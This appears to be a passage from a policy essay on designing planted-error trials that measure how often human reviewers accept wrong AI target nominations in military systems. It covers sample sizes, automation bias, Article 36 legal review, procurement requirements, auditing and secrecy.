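1. Testers collect recorded nominations for which they know the truth. They include real mistakes by the classifier, such as farm trucks it labelled as army transports, with the explanations it produced at the time.
2. They divide reviewers at random into groups. One sees nominations with the explanation display, one sees nominations without it, and one sees only the original video and other sources.
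3. Every group gets the same cases, the same time and the same access to intelligence staff. A commander presses them about the queue as she would on an ordinary day.
4. The testers report how many wrong nominations each group accepted and how many right ones it rejected.

One test group sees no nominations, because the software itself may do harm with or without an explanation display. In the meal experiment, on the pictures the software got wrong, people without the software were right far more often than people who had it. Testers should avoid writing the wrong explanations themselves, since invented ones might be easier to spot than real ones.

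### How many errors to plant

Suppose reviewers accept a share p of wrong nominations. If the planted errors are independent, the chance that reviewers catch all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 5%, testers need enough errors that reviewers who miss 5% would have less than a 5% chance of catching them all. That chance is 0.95⁵⁸, or about 0.051, with 58 errors and about 0.048 with 59, so 59 planted errors are enough if reviewers catch every one.

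If the reviewers miss one error, the testers need 93 errors to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. To show that it is below 1%, they need 299 errors with none missed.

If one nomination in twenty is a planted error, 59 errors require 1,180 nominations. At the earlier pace, four reviewers could review them in about two shifts. That result would describe only the team as a whole, and getting the same result for each reviewer would take each of them about eight shifts.

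Even good reviewers will often fail this test. In the experiments on explanations, the best result came from the factory inspectors with heat maps, who missed 3.1% of the software's errors. A team that good would have a 16% chance of catching all 59, and a team that missed 1% would have a 55% chance. A longer test that allows a few misses would be fairer to good reviewers.

The 59 errors also cannot show whether the display helped. Testers need about 80 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80% in the share of wrong nominations accepted. They need about 800 to detect a difference of seven percentage points, like the one among the radiologists. An army that ran one small exercise and found no significant difference would learn very little about its display. It could reach 800 by pooling results from many exercises that used the same method.

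### Suspicious reviewers and rare mistakes

Reviewers in an exercise know that nobody will die, and they may expect planted errors, in which case they will find more of them than they would on an ordinary night shift. Testers can reduce this problem by planting few errors at irregular intervals over several shifts, and by asking the reviewers afterwards what they suspected. Planting few errors also makes the exercise more realistic, since people check less carefully when a system is nearly always right. A short trial could miss this effect. In the word experiment, participants who saw recommendations lowered their thresholds between the first and second halves of just 20 decisions.

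Suspicion affects reviewers with and without the display, so the difference between the groups is more reliable than either group's score. That difference may still overstate the display's benefit, because suspicious reviewers may read explanations they would normally skip.

Planting errors among live nominations would remove most of the suspicion, but it is too dangerous. A planted nomination could lead to a real strike if the safeguard failed. Reviewers might also approve a strange but real nomination because they thought it was a test.

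Rare types of error are harder to cover. If 58 of the planted errors are farm trucks and one is a school bus, a perfect score shows almost nothing about buses, because reviewers who accept half of all bus errors would still have an even chance of rejecting that one. Testers would need 236 planted errors to set the same 5% limit separately for four types of error. They can take types from past investigations, such as the outdated database entry at Minab, but they can't test for types that nobody has thought of.

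### Legal review, purchase and audit

The results could inform the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. If reviewers accepted 4% of wrong nominations on desert roads and 50% near farms, a lawyer might approve the system only for the desert. But the legal review may never happen. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, points out that the protocol does not define "new" or "weapons, means and methods of warfare". Some military AI may therefore fall outside the requirement. The December draft in Geneva would also have states review later changes that significantly affect how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. But a new explanation display might change what people accept without changing any of those functions,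 so it might not trigger another review.

It may be better for armed forces to test the display as part of the purchase. Goussac and Boulanin want them to write testable requirements before they invite bids, because safeguards are difficult to add to a finished system. They also want states to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols. One requirement might be that, in the time an operation would allow, reviewers with the display accept no more wrong nominations than reviewers without it. This comparison is fair to the supplier, who controls the display but not the reviewers' training or workload.

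The army should then run the trial before it accepts the system. Goussac and Boulanin argue that states cannot simply rely on suppliers' assurances and need their own experts or trusted outside evaluators. A supplier that chose the planted errors could pick the ones its display exposes best. The system may also change after the trial, because companies increasingly sell AI as a service that they keep updating, and Britain's procurement model starts with a minimum usable version that is improved later. The contract could therefore require a shorter repeat of the trial after any update to the classifier or the display.

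Once the system is in use, auditors can check its logs to see how long reviewers spent on each nomination, which sources they opened and how often they refused. Auditors usually cannot work out the miss rate from the logs, because nobody may ever learn what was in the truck. But they can check whether the trial still applies. If reviewers had three minutes per nomination in the trial and now take 20 seconds, the army can no longer rely on the trial's results.

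### What ministries and the United Nations already ask for

No published defence ministry rule or United Nations text appears to require an army to count the wrong target nominations its reviewers accept. The Pentagon's directive requires a demonstration that people can exercise judgment, but only for some weapons. According to Goussac and Boulanin, the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI also calls for standard contract language on independent testing and performance monitoring. In November 2025 the British Ministry of Defence started a pilot called the AI Model Arena, which compares AI models on performance, reliability, robustness and security, but a classifier could do well on all four before any reviewer had used it.

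The December draft from the GGE on LAWS does not mention such a trial either, although without one a state could hardly know whether its measures against automation bias worked. The ICRC told states in August 2026 that testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" is essential to making human control meaningful.

States have not agreed on what such testing involves. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the Geneva talks said the draft limited testing to simulations so that battlefields would not become testing grounds. He added that it was still unclear what counted as a realistic simulation. An exercise with recorded nominations would stay within the draft's limit to simulations.

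Stop Killer Robots objects that simulations can indicate only how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave. This is a serious problem for predicting what a complex weapon will do on its own, but less serious for a trial of reviewers, who respond to nominations the software has already made. However, the trial will not have covered any new kinds of mistake the software makes later.

### Secrecy and changing conditions

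Armed forces have good reason to keep some results secret. An enemy who knew that reviewers usually accept covered trucks near ammunition stores as targets would know which decoys to build. The armed forces could still publish their method, the number of planted errors and the difference the display made, and show the types of error only to a parliamentary committee or to outside evaluators with security clearance.

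States could also share a basic set of unclassified test cases. According to UNODA, UNIDIR held four workshops during the September talks that used realistic autonomous weapons scenarios and legal questions about them. Testers would have to add images and target nominations to test reviewers with such scenarios.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker objection. Goussac and Boulanin note that it limits how much suppliers will reveal about their algorithms, but testers can count what reviewers accept without seeing the algorithm.

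Changing conditions are the harder problem. Goussac and Boulanin write that in Ukraine, opponents can cancel out an AI advantage within months by developing countermeasures. Test results would therefore need an expiry date, and the army would have to repeat the trial when it moved to a new district or the enemy changed its methods.

Repeated trials would fit into a schedule as short as that of the Pentagon's Replicator programme, though armies in a hurry may not want to spend the time. In 2023 the Pentagon gave Replicator 18 to 24 months to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems. The basic trial would take four reviewers two shifts. The larger comparison, with 800 planted errors per group, would take each group of four about 27 shifts.
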